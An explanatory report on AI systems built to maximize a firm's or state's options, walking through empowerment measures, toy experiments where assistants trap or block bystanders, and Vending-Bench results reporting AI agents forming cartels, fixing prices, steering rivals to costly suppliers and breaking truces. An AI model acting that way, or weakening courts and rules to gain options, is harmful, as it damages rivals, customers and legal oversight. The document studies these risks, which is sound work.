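# AI systems that maximize the options of firms and states

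## What empowerment measures, and how it could be applied to a firm or a state

Empowerment is a measure from information theory of how much an agent's actions can determine what happens next. It is high when the agent can reliably bring about many different futures, and zero when the agent's choices make no difference. Researchers first used the measure to study simulated organisms and robots. Over the past decade, some have also proposed it as a goal for AI assistants, which could help a person by widening the person's options without having to find out what the person wants.

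An option-maximizing AI has the final goal of raising the empowerment of its principal, the person or organization it acts for. The principal could be a firm or a state, for which more options might mean a larger share of a market, a friendlier regulator, or firmer control of territory and information. AI safety researchers already worry about instrumental power-seeking, in which an AI gathers resources or influence because they help with some other goal. An option-maximizing AI would seek options for their own sake and on its principal's behalf. Whether that changes the danger depends first on what empowerment measures.

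### The definition

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a single quantity behind advantages such as sugar around a bacterium, rank in a group of chimpanzees and money in a bank account. They argued that all of these provide options. Counting the available actions would not measure this, since many actions can lead to the same result and one action can lead to several. They used information theory instead, treating the agent's actions as a signal sent and the later state of the world, as the agent perceives it, as the signal received.

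Mutual information is the amount an observer learns about one thing, on average, by seeing another. Suppose the observer sees only the later state and tries to work out which action the agent took. If every action leaves the world in the same condition, the observer learns nothing, and the mutual information is zero bits. If the agent picks between two actions with equal probability and each leaves an unmistakable trace, the observer learns the answer to one yes-or-no question, which is one bit. The amount depends on how often the agent takes each action. Empowerment removes that dependence by taking the largest value that any way of choosing actions could produce, a maximum that engineers call channel capacity:

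E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the current state, A is the action (or a sequence of actions over n steps), S′ is the resulting state, and the maximum is taken over all probability distributions on A. Because of the maximum, the number describes a situation and does not measure anyone's conduct. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress in *Empowerment*, a survey of the field's early years, that it concerns only what the agent could do.

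Mutual information splits into two terms:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

H stands for entropy, the uncertainty about a quantity, measured in bits. The first term is the variety of outcomes, and the second is the unpredictability that remains once one knows the action. An agent scores well when it can bring about many different outcomes and each action reliably leads to its own outcome.

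In a world without chance, the second term is zero. The first is largest when the agent is equally likely to end in each of the k outcomes it can reach, which gives an entropy of log₂ k bits. One reachable outcome gives 0 bits, two give 1, and eight give 3. Salge and colleagues illustrate this with a maze in which an agent can step in four directions or stay put. Five moves allow 3,125 different sequences, but on an open floor those sequences lead to only 61 squares, so the empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.9 bits. Walls that put some of those squares out of reach lower the empowerment.

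Random variation in outcomes does not increase empowerment. Suppose an agent has two buttons, each of which tosses the same fair coin. The outcome has one bit of uncertainty, and knowing which button was pressed does not reduce it, so the agent's empowerment is zero. Change that happens regardless of what the agent does is also excluded. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) reports an empowerment of exactly zero over one, two and three steps in a small simulated world whose state keeps changing but which offers only one action. Similarly, a firm gets no credit for sales growth that comes only from a rising market.

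Anyone who applies the formula has to choose a horizon, which is the number of steps to look ahead, and which features of the later state count. In an example from Klyubin and colleagues, turning a page with the left or the right hand is one action if only the visible page matters, and two if the feeling in the hands matters as well. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the second choice explicit by adding a "sensor" to the formula, a matrix that picks out the components of the future the agent seeks to control. An animal's senses determine which features count for it, but nothing comparable determines them for a company.

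### Potential and actual behaviour

The maximum takes a lot of computation, and there is rarely any data on actions that a person or firm never takes, so most experiments drop it. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, call the resulting quantity effective empowerment. It is the mutual information between a person's current action and the state a random number of steps later, summed over time with later steps discounted. It is calculated from how the person and the assistant actually behave. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, calls a one-step version "on-policy empowerment" and notes that it can never exceed the true value.

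When an agent picks its actions at random, the mutual information between those actions and their outcomes can be far lower than its empowerment. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes an agent with 100 actions, 99 with the same effect and one with a different effect. If the agent picks at random, the mutual information is under a tenth of a bit. Its empowerment is a full bit, because it could choose the odd action half the time.

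The difference between empowerment and effective empowerment could be larger still for organizations. The mutual information cannot exceed the uncertainty about the action itself, so an agent that always does the same thing in the same circumstances has an effective empowerment of zero, even if it could have acted otherwise. A ministry that followed its rulebook exactly would score near zero even if it had enormous unused powers. The literature does not always keep the two measures distinct. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, explain effective empowerment with two agents in locked rooms, only one of whom has a key, and they give the key-holder the higher score even if it never chooses to leave. That is correct for the original measure, but their formula for effective empowerment uses the agents' actual behaviour, so a key that is never used adds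 nothing. An AI that maximizes effective empowerment therefore gets credit for the options its principal exercises, but not for those held in reserve, which the original measure counts.

### Why researchers proposed it as a way to help

An assistant that does not know a person's goal is usually designed to infer it from the person's actions and then help with it. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which this inference fails. A robot operates four doors, and a person wants to go through door C. A robot that guesses the person's goal mistakenly settles on B. A robot that raises the person's empowerment opens both B and C. Opening A or D would not raise it further, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C.

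Du and colleagues tested the idea on a grid where heavy blocks hemmed in a simulated person and only the assistant could move them. With the person in the middle and a block on each side, the goal-guessing assistant always succeeded when it had two candidate goals and one of them was right. It succeeded in 55% of trials when its short list left out the true goal, and in 50% when it treated every square as a candidate. It typically failed by pushing a block onto the square the person was heading for. The empowerment assistant always succeeded but took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 for the goal-guessing assistant when its short list included the true goal. So maximizing empowerment is useful when the assistant doesn't know the person's goal, but an assistant that does know the goal should not use this method. In their more general method, Du and colleagues added empowerment, with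 an adjustable weight, to an ordinary reward for things like avoiding collisions.

Four years later, Myers and colleagues applied the approach to larger settings, including the cooperative cooking game Overcooked. They also proved that effective empowerment over a long enough horizon sets a lower bound on the person's average reward, provided that the person tends to choose better actions over worse ones, every state can be reached given enough time, and the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states. The last condition is a strong one, because people want a small, uneven selection of the possible futures, and firms want a still narrower one.

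These are early papers, and more recent work has attacked the measure itself. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that channel capacity has no clear interpretation in terms of goals, when the ability to attain goals is a large part of what people mean by power. They propose a replacement. For each goal in a wide range of possible ones, take the probability that the person would attain it if they tried, with a discount for delay. Raise that probability to some power ζ (zeta) greater than 1, add up the results, and take the logarithm:

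power = log₂ Σ (probability of attaining goal g)^ζ

A person who can attain any one of k goals for sure again gets log₂ k bits, so the two measures agree in the simplest case. They differ once results are uncertain. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, explain the exponent ζ with the example of a person who must choose between two coin tosses, which have four different possible results between them. That person's empowerment is one bit, because choosing a coin narrows the possible results from four to two. The person can give any one result at most a ½ chance, so with ζ = 2, the value Heitzig and Potham favour, each result contributes (½)² = ¼ and the goal-based measure is log₂(4 × ¼) = 0.

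### Three ways to define an organization's empowerment

Applying empowerment to a firm or a state requires treating the organization as a single agent and ignoring conflicts between departments, shareholders and ministries. Writers on social power often make a similar assumption. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (Albarracin, de Jager and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical paper, summarizes the traditional view of state and corporate power as leverage, meaning greater influence over the future. This influence can be quantified in at least three ways.

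The most direct way to measure the empowerment of a firm or state is to apply the 2005 formula as it stands. The organization is the agent, and its actions are its official acts. For a firm, these are the contracts its officers sign, the prices it posts and the resolutions of its board, and for a state, they are its laws, decrees and deployments. The organization's empowerment is the greatest amount of information those acts can carry about the later state of the world. Customers, rivals, courts and the organization's own staff count as part of the environment, and their reactions affect how predictable the effects of its acts are.

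Official acts include more than what the members can do one by one. In *Distributed Knowing How* (2025), a paper on the logic of group ability, a group can inherit actions from its subgroups, combine their actions into joint ones, and have irreducible actions that no smaller subgroup can perform. A merger that needs the vote of the full board would be irreducible. The definition also avoids the need to build a firm's figure up from its employees' figures. That would not be straightforward because, according to *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, the single-agent formula does not extend directly to several interacting agents.

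Heitzig and Potham designed their measure for individuals, and they combine the individual figures in a way that is strongly averse to inequality. In a single sentence of a footnote, they mention that one could instead define the collective power of any group by its capability to attain collective goals. For a firm or state, the formula would keep the same form, but the sum would run over goals the organization might have as a body. The footnote doesn't specify who would choose those goals. A list of goals a state's government might adopt would give a different number from a list its citizens might agree on.

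Both quantities would be very hard to compute for a real organization. A developer would more likely use a readily available substitute, such as cash, market share, territory, or legal discretion (the range of decisions that the law leaves to the organization). This would reverse the reasoning of Klyubin and colleagues, who considered money and status too specific to be universal measures and proposed empowerment to unify them. Substitutes had drawbacks even on the small grid that Du and colleagues used. They tried replacing the full calculation with a quicker one, the spread of final states over random runs. When the person was in a corner behind two blocks, the success rate fell only from 100% to 99%, but the average route grew from 5.2 steps to 8.8. The rougher measure occasionally led the assistant to block the goal.

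### How the definitions disagree about one small firm

For example, a bakery has $60,000 in the bank. Over the next year, its owner might want to carry on as now, close and pay off the staff, open a second shop, or supply the local schools. At present only the first two are possible. This week, an AI can either keep the money, spend $10,000 on a printer that puts any of 31 designs on the bread bags, or spend $40,000 on both an option to lease a second shop and a permit to supply schools, which are available only this week. In this example, every result is certain and the remaining cash buys nothing else within the year.

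| Move | Empowerment through official acts | Power over the four goals | Cash left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the money | 1 bit (2 outcomes) | 1 bit (2 goals) | $60,000 |
| Buy the printer | 5 bits (32 outcomes) | 1 bit (2 goals) | $50,000 |
| Buy the lease option and permit | 2 bits (4 outcomes) | 2 bits (4 goals) | $20,000 |

With the printer, the bakery can stay open with any of 31 designs or close, for a total of 32 distinguishable outcomes. An AI that maximizes empowerment through official acts therefore buys the printer. One that maximizes power over goals buys the lease option and the permit, and one that maximizes cash does nothing. If the owner is going to stay open with the same bags regardless, effective empowerment is zero in every row and can't be used to choose between them.

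The printer example illustrates a theorem. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an assistant maximizing empowerment can prefer an interface that gives a person broad influence over things that matter to no goal over one that lets them attain every goal they might hold. The disparity can be arbitrarily large. The reverse cannot happen, because anyone who can reliably attain distinct goals must have at least a certain amount of empowerment. The last row of the table is exactly at that minimum. It is less clear how often the measures disagree outside contrived examples. In the paper's simulations of random one-step environments, which excluded the contrived failures by construction, the scores were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time.

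Both measures depend heavily on how the analyst describes the bakery's world. If the analyst leaves the bag designs out of the state, the printer's empowerment falls from five bits to one. If the analyst replaces the goal "carry on" with 31 separate goals, one for each design, the printer's goal-based figure rises to five. More generally, Heitzig and Potham prove that for a single choice, the goal-based measure is never below empowerment if every distinct outcome counts as a goal, ζ equals 1 and the person chooses perfectly. The gap between the first two definitions therefore depends largely on which differences in the world anyone could care about, and on how much a gamble is worth. The designers of an option-maximizing AI for a firm would have to settle both questions, which partly undermines the original promise of help without knowledge of goals.

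The example understates the value of cash. If the lease and the permit had stayed on sale all year, the bakery that kept its money could have bought them later, and the first row would have scored at least as well as the third. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* defines agency only over feasible policies, and a firm's money strongly affects which policies are feasible. Money is a reasonable proxy for options as long as there is something to buy before the horizon ends.

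### Whether anyone has built one

Nobody appears to have built an option-maximizing AI for an organization. Searches of research papers up to December 2026 found no version that serves a firm or a group. Those searches did not cover news reports or product pages, and a company could keep such a system secret.

The most closely related work, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025), describes a coding assistant for individual programmers, trained on programs that people had already written. Another language model estimated how predictable each continuation was, and the assistant learned to fill in the longest predictable stretch and stop where the programmer had a real decision to make. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong baseline 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often. With a simulated programmer on hard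 coding problems, it raised the success rate by an average of 192% over an assistant with ordinary fine-tuning. The training uses predictability to approximate empowerment instead of calculating it directly, which Ellis and colleagues justify under certain assumptions.

For firms and states, the evidence has to come from formal results, toy environments, and AI agents that pursue related goals such as profit or victory.

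## Does raising one organization's options take options from others?

The main worry about an option-maximizing AI is that it would widen its principal's options by narrowing other people's. The argument has five premises:

1. The AI raises the organization's measured options.
2. More measured options mean more real power, in the sense of control over outcomes that others also care about.
3. In a shared world, some of that power comes at other people's expense.
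4. The AI is capable enough to take it.
5. Nothing stops it.

If all five hold, a firm that asks its AI only for more room to act will leave its rivals, customers or regulators with less, even if nobody intends this. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018) describes game characters whose objective is to keep their own empowerment high and another agent's low. An option-maximizing AI's objective would not include reducing anyone else's options, so any harm to others would be a side effect.

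The evidence on these premises comes from formal results and small simulated worlds.

In toy settings, AI assistants trained to increase a measure of options do increase it. An AI for a real firm would have to rely on a rough substitute such as market share, and might pursue the substitute without giving the firm any new options. Even then, if the AI raised market share by taking a rival's customers, the rival would still lose them.

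### Do more measured options mean more power?

The inference from measured options to real power is weaker, as the bakery's printer showed. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a starker example. A person has four possible goals and three moves. One assistant lets the person use a board of seven switches but blocks the way to all four goals. The person can flip one switch or none at each move, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. The other assistant locks the board and opens the way to the goals. The person can reach any one of the four goals at the first, second or third move, or reach none, which gives 13 possible histories, or about 3.7 bits. An AI that maximizes empowerment therefore acts like the first assistant, even though the switches are useless to the person.

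A government that controls a port might be able to decide, for each of three neighbouring countries, whether that country can ship goods through it. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible outcomes, or 3 bits. A postal ministry that can pick any of eight designs for a new stamp also has 3 bits. The two score the same on this measure, even though the government could use the port to cut off a neighbour's grain.

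Control of the port might offer more options over a longer horizon, because tolls and leverage over the neighbours would open up further choices. But the result still depends on which features the designer counts, as it did with the bakery's bag designs. Simulated flocks show how much this choice can affect behaviour. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* contrasts two such flocks. In earlier work, agents that maximized the number of different views they could reach gathered into a single aligned flock. Agents that maximized control over their own heading split into two streams moving in opposite directions. The two models differ in other ways too, but the researchers single out the choice of sensor as important.

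Power also requires knowing which action leads where. In another example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person has two goals and a control for each. Each control works nine times in ten and otherwise does nothing useful. If someone secretly swaps the wires, the person never gets what they want, but the information from the controls to the results is still 0.9 bits. A ministry whose orders regularly produced the opposite of what it wanted, and whose officials had not yet learned the pattern, could therefore score as high as an effective one.

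These failures are less serious in worlds without trivial variety. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues used random environments in which every outcome was a possible goal. The state where a person's results revealed the most about their goal was, on average, at the 98th percentile for empowerment. I would not expect such close agreement in real cases, because a large organization controls many things that matter to nobody. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) reaches a related conclusion about power in general, which is that an agent's options cannot always be ranked by power.

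An option-maximizing AI might spend its effort on stamps, which would be wasteful but would hurt nobody. Its owners would presumably notice and restrict the measure to things they care about, such as customers, land or legal permissions. Other people want those things too, so making the measure track power more closely also makes it more likely that the organization's gains will come at someone else's expense.

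### The leases and the road

Suppose a firm and a rival each plan to open one shop next year. Each has four sites to choose from, with no overlap, so each has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The firm's AI can take exclusive leases on all four of the rival's sites, which leaves the rival with only one possible outcome, no shop. It can instead pay for a new road that makes four more sites usable for each company.

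| | Firm | Rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2 bits (4 sites) | 2 bits (4 sites) | 4 bits |
| Exclusive leases | 3 bits (8 sites) | 0 bits (no shop) | 3 bits |
| New road | 3 bits (8 sites) | 3 bits (8 sites) | 6 bits |

The firm gains one bit either way. The AI may be able to predict what happens to the rival, but its objective includes only the firm's options, so the leases and the road get the same score. Another consideration, such as price, would have to settle the choice, so the AI takes the leases if they are cheaper. If the road needs three years to build and the AI looks only one year ahead, the road gets a score of zero.

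The premise that power comes at other people's expense is therefore true of only some moves. How often it holds depends on how many of the available gains resemble the leases, and the definition of empowerment doesn't determine that number.

An AI system that maximizes a firm's options has a reason to reduce a rival's options if the rival can get in the firm's way. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* treats each agent's actions as a signal to its own future and everyone else's actions as noise in that signal. In one experiment, an elastic tendon joins the tips of two motorized pendulums, and each pendulum maximizes its empowerment, measured as control over its own angle. When one motor is much stronger, its pendulum tends to swing upright, stay there and hold the other one down through the tendon. When the motors are similar, both pendulums can stand upright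 together, but each generally has less empowerment than a strong pendulum that dominates a weak one. The stronger party therefore loses some empowerment by sharing.

The tie also breaks if the AI's description of the world includes the rival's business. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* uses the term "transfer empowerment" for the influence that one agent's actions could have on what another agent later perceives. If the firm's measure includes this influence, the power to decide whether the rival opens can add as much as one bit. The leases provide that power, but the road does not. An AI that maximized potential options would try to keep this choice open. It would therefore value a dependent rival more than a bankrupt one, because driving the rival out of business for good would remove the choice.

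Selfish maximization does not always lower total empowerment. Salge and colleagues, summarizing earlier work on agents that share a world, report that the outcome depends heavily on the scenario, and that overall empowerment ends up high in some scenarios. In the simulated flock, for example, the 125 agents normally align with their neighbours, and average empowerment falls as they do. When each agent maximized its own empowerment instead, the average stayed much higher.

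In a variation on the flock that is closer to an AI serving one organization, the researchers made one of 100 agents the leader and had all the others maximize its empowerment. The leader's empowerment rose as it moved against the flock, while the others lined up with one another and gave up their own freedom of direction. The helpers lost options in the simulation, but a firm's AI could also take options from outsiders.

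### The Disempower-Grid experiments

Yang and colleagues tested the effect on third parties directly in a set of small grid worlds called Disempower-Grid, each with a user, an assistant that serves the user, and a bystander. The first version of their paper, *When Empowerment Disempowers*, demonstrated the problem on four example grids. The user and the bystander each earned a reward for reaching a star, and both could stand on it at once, so their goals did not conflict. Yet on one grid, an assistant that could push and pull boxes blocked a hallway the bystander needed. It did this under all four objectives they tried: an estimate of the user's empowerment and three simpler measures of how many places the user could reach.

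The revised version, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, adds a theorem about when such harm accumulates. Call an action a trade-off if it raises the user's long-run empowerment by at least δ_U and lowers the bystander's by at least δ_B, where both amounts are greater than zero. Compare the trained assistant with a reference assistant, and let η be the extra amount of trade-off actions that the trained one takes, summed over time with later steps discounted. Let ε be the most that the bystander could gain from all the other differences between the two assistants. Then

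bystander's loss ≥ η · δ_B − ε

and the assistant disempowers the bystander whenever η · δ_B is greater than ε.

Suppose a firm's AI signs the equivalent of ten more exclusive leases than the firm would have signed otherwise, and each takes at least 0.2 bits from a rival. If the AI's other actions, such as drawing more shoppers to the district, together give the rival back at most 1.5 bits, the rival loses at least 10 × 0.2 − 1.5 = 0.5 bits. Yang and colleagues treat bottlenecks as a special case. An action that closes a passage, leaving the bystander with fewer reachable places and less empowerment, counts as a trade-off if it also helps the user. An exclusive lease on a rival's site fits this description.

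The theorem is close to simple arithmetic. If the total harm from trade-offs exceeds the largest possible compensation, the bystander is worse off. The theorem doesn't show that an assistant maximizing empowerment will choose those trade-offs, which has to be tested with experiments.

Yang and colleagues generated 400 random layouts on 5×5 grids, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. The weakest assistant had a body on the grid and could only push adjacent boxes, while the next could also pull them. The third had no body and could move any box at any time. The most capable could also freeze the bystander for three steps. In each layout, the researchers trained one assistant to maximize the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither objective included the bystander's empowerment, which the researchers measured after training. They counted a layout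 as disempowering if the bystander had less empowerment than it would with an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant can do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The standard errors are 2 to 5 percentage points. The results for the two objectives are statistically indistinguishable for the assistants with bodies but clearly different for those without.

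The results for the most capable assistant complicate the simple argument. Maximizing the user's empowerment disempowered bystanders in 27% of layouts, while inferring the user's goal, the method that empowerment was supposed to improve on, did so in 96%. If these results carried over to firms, an AI that pursued a specific business goal would be more dangerous to rivals than one that pursued options in general.

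Some of the ways the assistants caused harm also fit the argument better than others. Yang and colleagues looked closely at some of the layouts with the most disempowerment. An assistant that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stayed on the goal itself. This happened under empowerment maximization but not under goal inference. An assistant that could also pull boxes used them to build a narrow gap and stood in it. But in the layout they examined for the bodiless assistant without the freezing power, the bystander began trapped in a corner and the assistant left it there. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box, but a firm that fails to rescue a struggling rival has not taken anything from it in the ordinary sense.

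Some comparisons in the table are less reliable because the reference is a random assistant. When the assistant can freeze the bystander, a random one will presumably do so now and then, which lowers the standard the trained assistant has to meet. The fall from 31% to 27% is therefore weak evidence, and it is also within sampling error. The comparison between 27% and 96% is sounder because both figures use the same reference.

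The rates are weak evidence of how often a firm's AI would harm rivals. The program that generated the layouts always boxed in the user at the start and kept the remaining boxes off the bystander's shortest path, so the user had a great deal to gain and the bystander had freedom to lose. A dominant firm, unlike the user, already has many options at the start.

### Would the low rate hold for a firm that understands its rivals?

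Yang and colleagues suggest an explanation for the contrast. An assistant trying to get the user to a particular place treats the bystander's movements as interference, which it can remove by freezing the bystander. An assistant that maximizes empowerment estimates the user's options by simulating many short futures in which the bystander moves at random. These estimates already account for the bystander's movements, so the assistant has less reason to stop them. Yang and colleagues did not test this hypothesis by changing how the assistant models the bystander.

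A firm's AI would have data on its rivals' prices, contracts and past reactions, so it would not model them as moving at random. To see what difference this makes, suppose a firm must bid on one of four sites, and a richer rival also bids on one. If they choose the same site, the rival gets it and the firm opens nowhere. The AI measures the firm's options only by where the firm opens. Without the rival, the firm is certain to open at whichever of the four sites it chooses, which gives it 2 bits.

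| How the AI models the rival | Firm's empowerment with the rival present | Gain from removing the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Bids on a random site | 1.5 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Always bids on the same site | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Sees the firm's bid and tops it | 0 bits | 2 bits |

A rival that bids on one of the four sites at random blocks a quarter of the firm's bids, whichever site the firm chooses, which leaves the firm ¾ × 2 = 1.5 bits. If the rival always bids on the same site, the firm keeps its full 2 bits, because it can still bring about four outcomes, a shop on any of the other three sites or no shop. If the rival watches the firm and outbids it every time, only one outcome is possible, and the firm has 0 bits.

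Better modelling therefore removes the incentive to attack a rival whose behavior is fixed, but greatly increases the incentive to attack one that reacts. Companies in the same market react to each other, so the 27% figure gives little reassurance about firms.

The example also casts some doubt on the proposed explanation. Even the random rival reduces the firm's options by half a bit, so modelling others as random does not by itself remove the reason to get rid of them. On the grids, the score counted only the user's own position three steps ahead, so a bystander could affect it only by getting in the user's way within those steps. Freezing the bystander may have brought little benefit because the measure was so narrow and short-term. An AI that looked years ahead and counted market position would have more to gain from getting rid of rivals.

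### Competition between agents with unrelated goals

Conflict over options can also arise when no one is maximizing them. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, studied two agents with ordinary goals in a maze of 31 squares, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. They measured each agent's POWER, the average future reward it can expect from a given position across many randomly drawn goals. A position with high POWER is useful for many purposes. The researchers drew the agents' goals independently, so neither goal revealed anything about the other.

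The human agent learned first, as if the AI did not yet exist. The AI agent then learned how best to act against the human's fixed behaviour. For every pair of positions in the maze, Harris and simonsdsuo calculated the POWER of both agents and correlated the two. A negative correlation means situations that are useful to one agent tend to be bad for the other.

| | Agents can share a square | Agents cannot share a square |
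|---|---|---|
| Short planning horizon | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long planning horizon | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, even though the agents' goals were unrelated. When the agents could share squares, the human's POWER was lower wherever the AI had a good position, but the human's position had little effect on the AI's POWER.

A rule against sharing a square made the conflict milder between short-sighted agents and worse between far-sighted ones. Short-sighted agents both lost POWER by standing next to each other, so they had a common interest in keeping apart. With far-sighted agents, the rule allowed the AI to trap the human in a dead-end corridor, and the AI's POWER was highest in exactly the situations where it could do this. When the planning horizon was varied, the trap became valuable fairly abruptly once the AI looked far enough ahead.

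These correlations measure what different situations were worth to the agents, not how often the agents fought. The set-up also encouraged conflict, because the human could not adapt to the AI and each agent's reward depended on where both agents stood, so even "unrelated" goals concerned the same shared situation. The results still support the premise that some gains in power reduce the power of others, since useful positions in the small maze were scarce enough to set the agents against each other. But this applies to any capable AI whose goal depends on a shared world, including one told to maximize a firm's profit, which would also have a reason to hold the corridor.

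### Capability and restraint

Making an AI more capable can reduce harm or increase it. Among Yang and colleagues' empowerment-maximizing assistants, the rate of disempowerment fell from 56% to 31% when the assistant lost its body and gained the ability to move any box. They suspect that an assistant with more ways to help the user is less likely to harm the bystander by accident. In the earlier example, a more capable AI can build more roads as well as sign more leases. The maze experiments suggest that capability can also increase harm, since only the far-sighted AI gained from the trap.

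In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) forecast that AI systems would concentrate power in fewer hands as the systems planned further ahead and acted with less human involvement. They based this forecast on general considerations, not measurements. Business simulations, which the account of market dominance covers, test more directly whether current AI agents can take a market from their competitors.

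The experiments provide the least evidence on whether anything would stop the AI, because they are mostly set up so that nothing does. Yang and colleagues' bystander follows a fixed path-planning rule and does not learn from being blocked, and Harris and simonsdsuo's human agent never updates its behaviour either. Real rivals can sue, merge, lobby or buy an AI of their own. The pendulum results suggest that this ability to respond matters, since two motors of similar strength could both end up upright. The firm could also change the AI's objective. Yang and colleagues found that including the bystander's options in the objective reduced the harm but made the outcome worse for the user.

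An option-maximizing AI would take some of these restraints into account without being told to. If it expects a court to cancel the leases and ban the firm from the district, the leases no longer add options, so it chooses the road. But the court's power to do this lowers the firm's score, as does every rule that forbids something the firm could otherwise do. The AI would therefore have the same reason to weaken the court or rewrite the rule as it had for signing the leases, which is that doing so would give the firm more options.

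## Market dominance

A firm dominates a market when it can change its prices or terms without losing much business, because its customers and suppliers have no better alternative. Empowerment measures part of this. Suppose a company has a vending machine and can charge any of eight prices for a drink, from $1.50 to $2.20 in ten-cent steps. A rival's machine next to it sells the same drinks for $1.55, so the company gets every customer at $1.50 and none at the seven higher prices. If the measure counts only the number of drinks sold, the eight prices lead to two results, which is 1 bit of empowerment. If the rival left, fewer people would buy a drink at each higher price, so the eight prices would lead to eight different results, which is 3 bits.

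### How a firm's options grow

The simplest way to gain options is to grow. A company that can fill a machine with any of four product ranges has 2 bits of options, and with ten machines it has 20, because it can choose for each one separately. Large orders bring discounts, and a large cash reserve lets a company survive a price war that would ruin a smaller one. None of this reduces rivals' options until the good locations run out.

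Exclusive contracts remove rivals from a location directly. If the landlord agrees to host only one company's machine, the $1.55 price limit disappears. The contract will probably bind the company too, perhaps to a fixed rent or a minimum term, so the company gains freedom to set prices but loses some of its other options. An option-maximizing AI would look for contracts that bind only the other party.

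A company can also buy the town's only drinks wholesaler and then decide whether each rival gets stock, and at what price. As with the port, the power to supply or refuse three rivals would add 3 bits if the measure counts what happens to the rivals.

A company that acquires a rival is no longer limited by that rival's reactions, and it gains control of the rival's machines, contracts and staff. The acquisition uses cash that could have bought other options, and it often leads a competition authority to investigate.

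Finally, a company can leave its rival in business but make it dependent. A rival that buys its goods from the company can't easily undercut it, and the company can push the rival's prices up or down by changing what it charges for them.

These steps can build on each other. Large orders lower a firm's costs, which lets it resell to its rivals at a profit. Once the rivals rely on those supplies, the firm can attach conditions to supplying them.

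### Better service and exclusion

Competition law allows a firm to be large. In the Grinnell case of 1966, the US Supreme Court distinguished between monopoly power that a firm wilfully acquires or maintains and growth that comes from a better product, business skill or historical accident. European Union law draws a similar line when it protects "competition on the merits". Agreements between competitors fall under a stricter rule. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, makes it illegal for competitors to fix prices or divide up customers, even if the firms are small.

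Empowerment does not reflect this distinction. In the example, the company could stock better drinks, for which customers will pay up to 30 cents more than the rival charges, or sign the exclusive contract with the landlord.

| | Sales results the company can choose between | Company's empowerment | Machines customers can buy from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same drinks as the rival | 2 | 1 bit | 2 |
| Better drinks | 5 | 2.3 bits | 2 |
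| Exclusive contract | 8 | 3 bits | 1 |

With better drinks, the company can charge $1.50, $1.60, $1.70 or $1.80 and sell a different amount at each price, but its rival still keeps it from selling anything at higher prices. With the contract, all eight prices give different results, so an AI that maximized the company's options would sign the contract.

The leases and the road gave the firm equal scores, but here exclusion scores higher than good service, because good service leaves the rival in place. If the better drinks also got the company invited into other buildings, though, they could easily be worth more than the contract.

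### Vending-Bench

The closest evidence on how an option-maximizing AI would compete comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests how AI agents run businesses. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the startup's solo test, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The agent orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers (some of them dishonest) and handles late deliveries and refund demands. Its score is the year-end bank balance, averaged over five runs. Each agent starts with $500, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed.

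In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. *Andon Labs*, an online profile of the company, quotes the instructions given to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview: after a year, only the most profitable agents would continue operating, and the others would be shut down. Under this rule, an agent can benefit from a rival's loss even if its own profit doesn't rise, so the Arena probably encourages attacks on rivals more than an ordinary instruction to make money would.

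The table gives results from 2026. The Claude Opus 4.6 results come from Futurism, and the May and June results come from two Andon Labs posts, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The July results come from TechFeed and from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes the GPT models, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI makes Kimi K3.

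| Model | Solo test | Arena | Conduct towards rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro | – | Formed a cartel and steered rivals to expensive suppliers |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | Well below earlier Opus models | Lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 | Fixed prices, less often than earlier Claude models |
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | Below Opus 4.7 | Lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | Proposed every price agreement |
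| GPT-5.5 (June) | – | Beat Fable 5 | Accepted no price agreement |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | $11,182, a record | Second, about $7,000 | Broke 11 truces |
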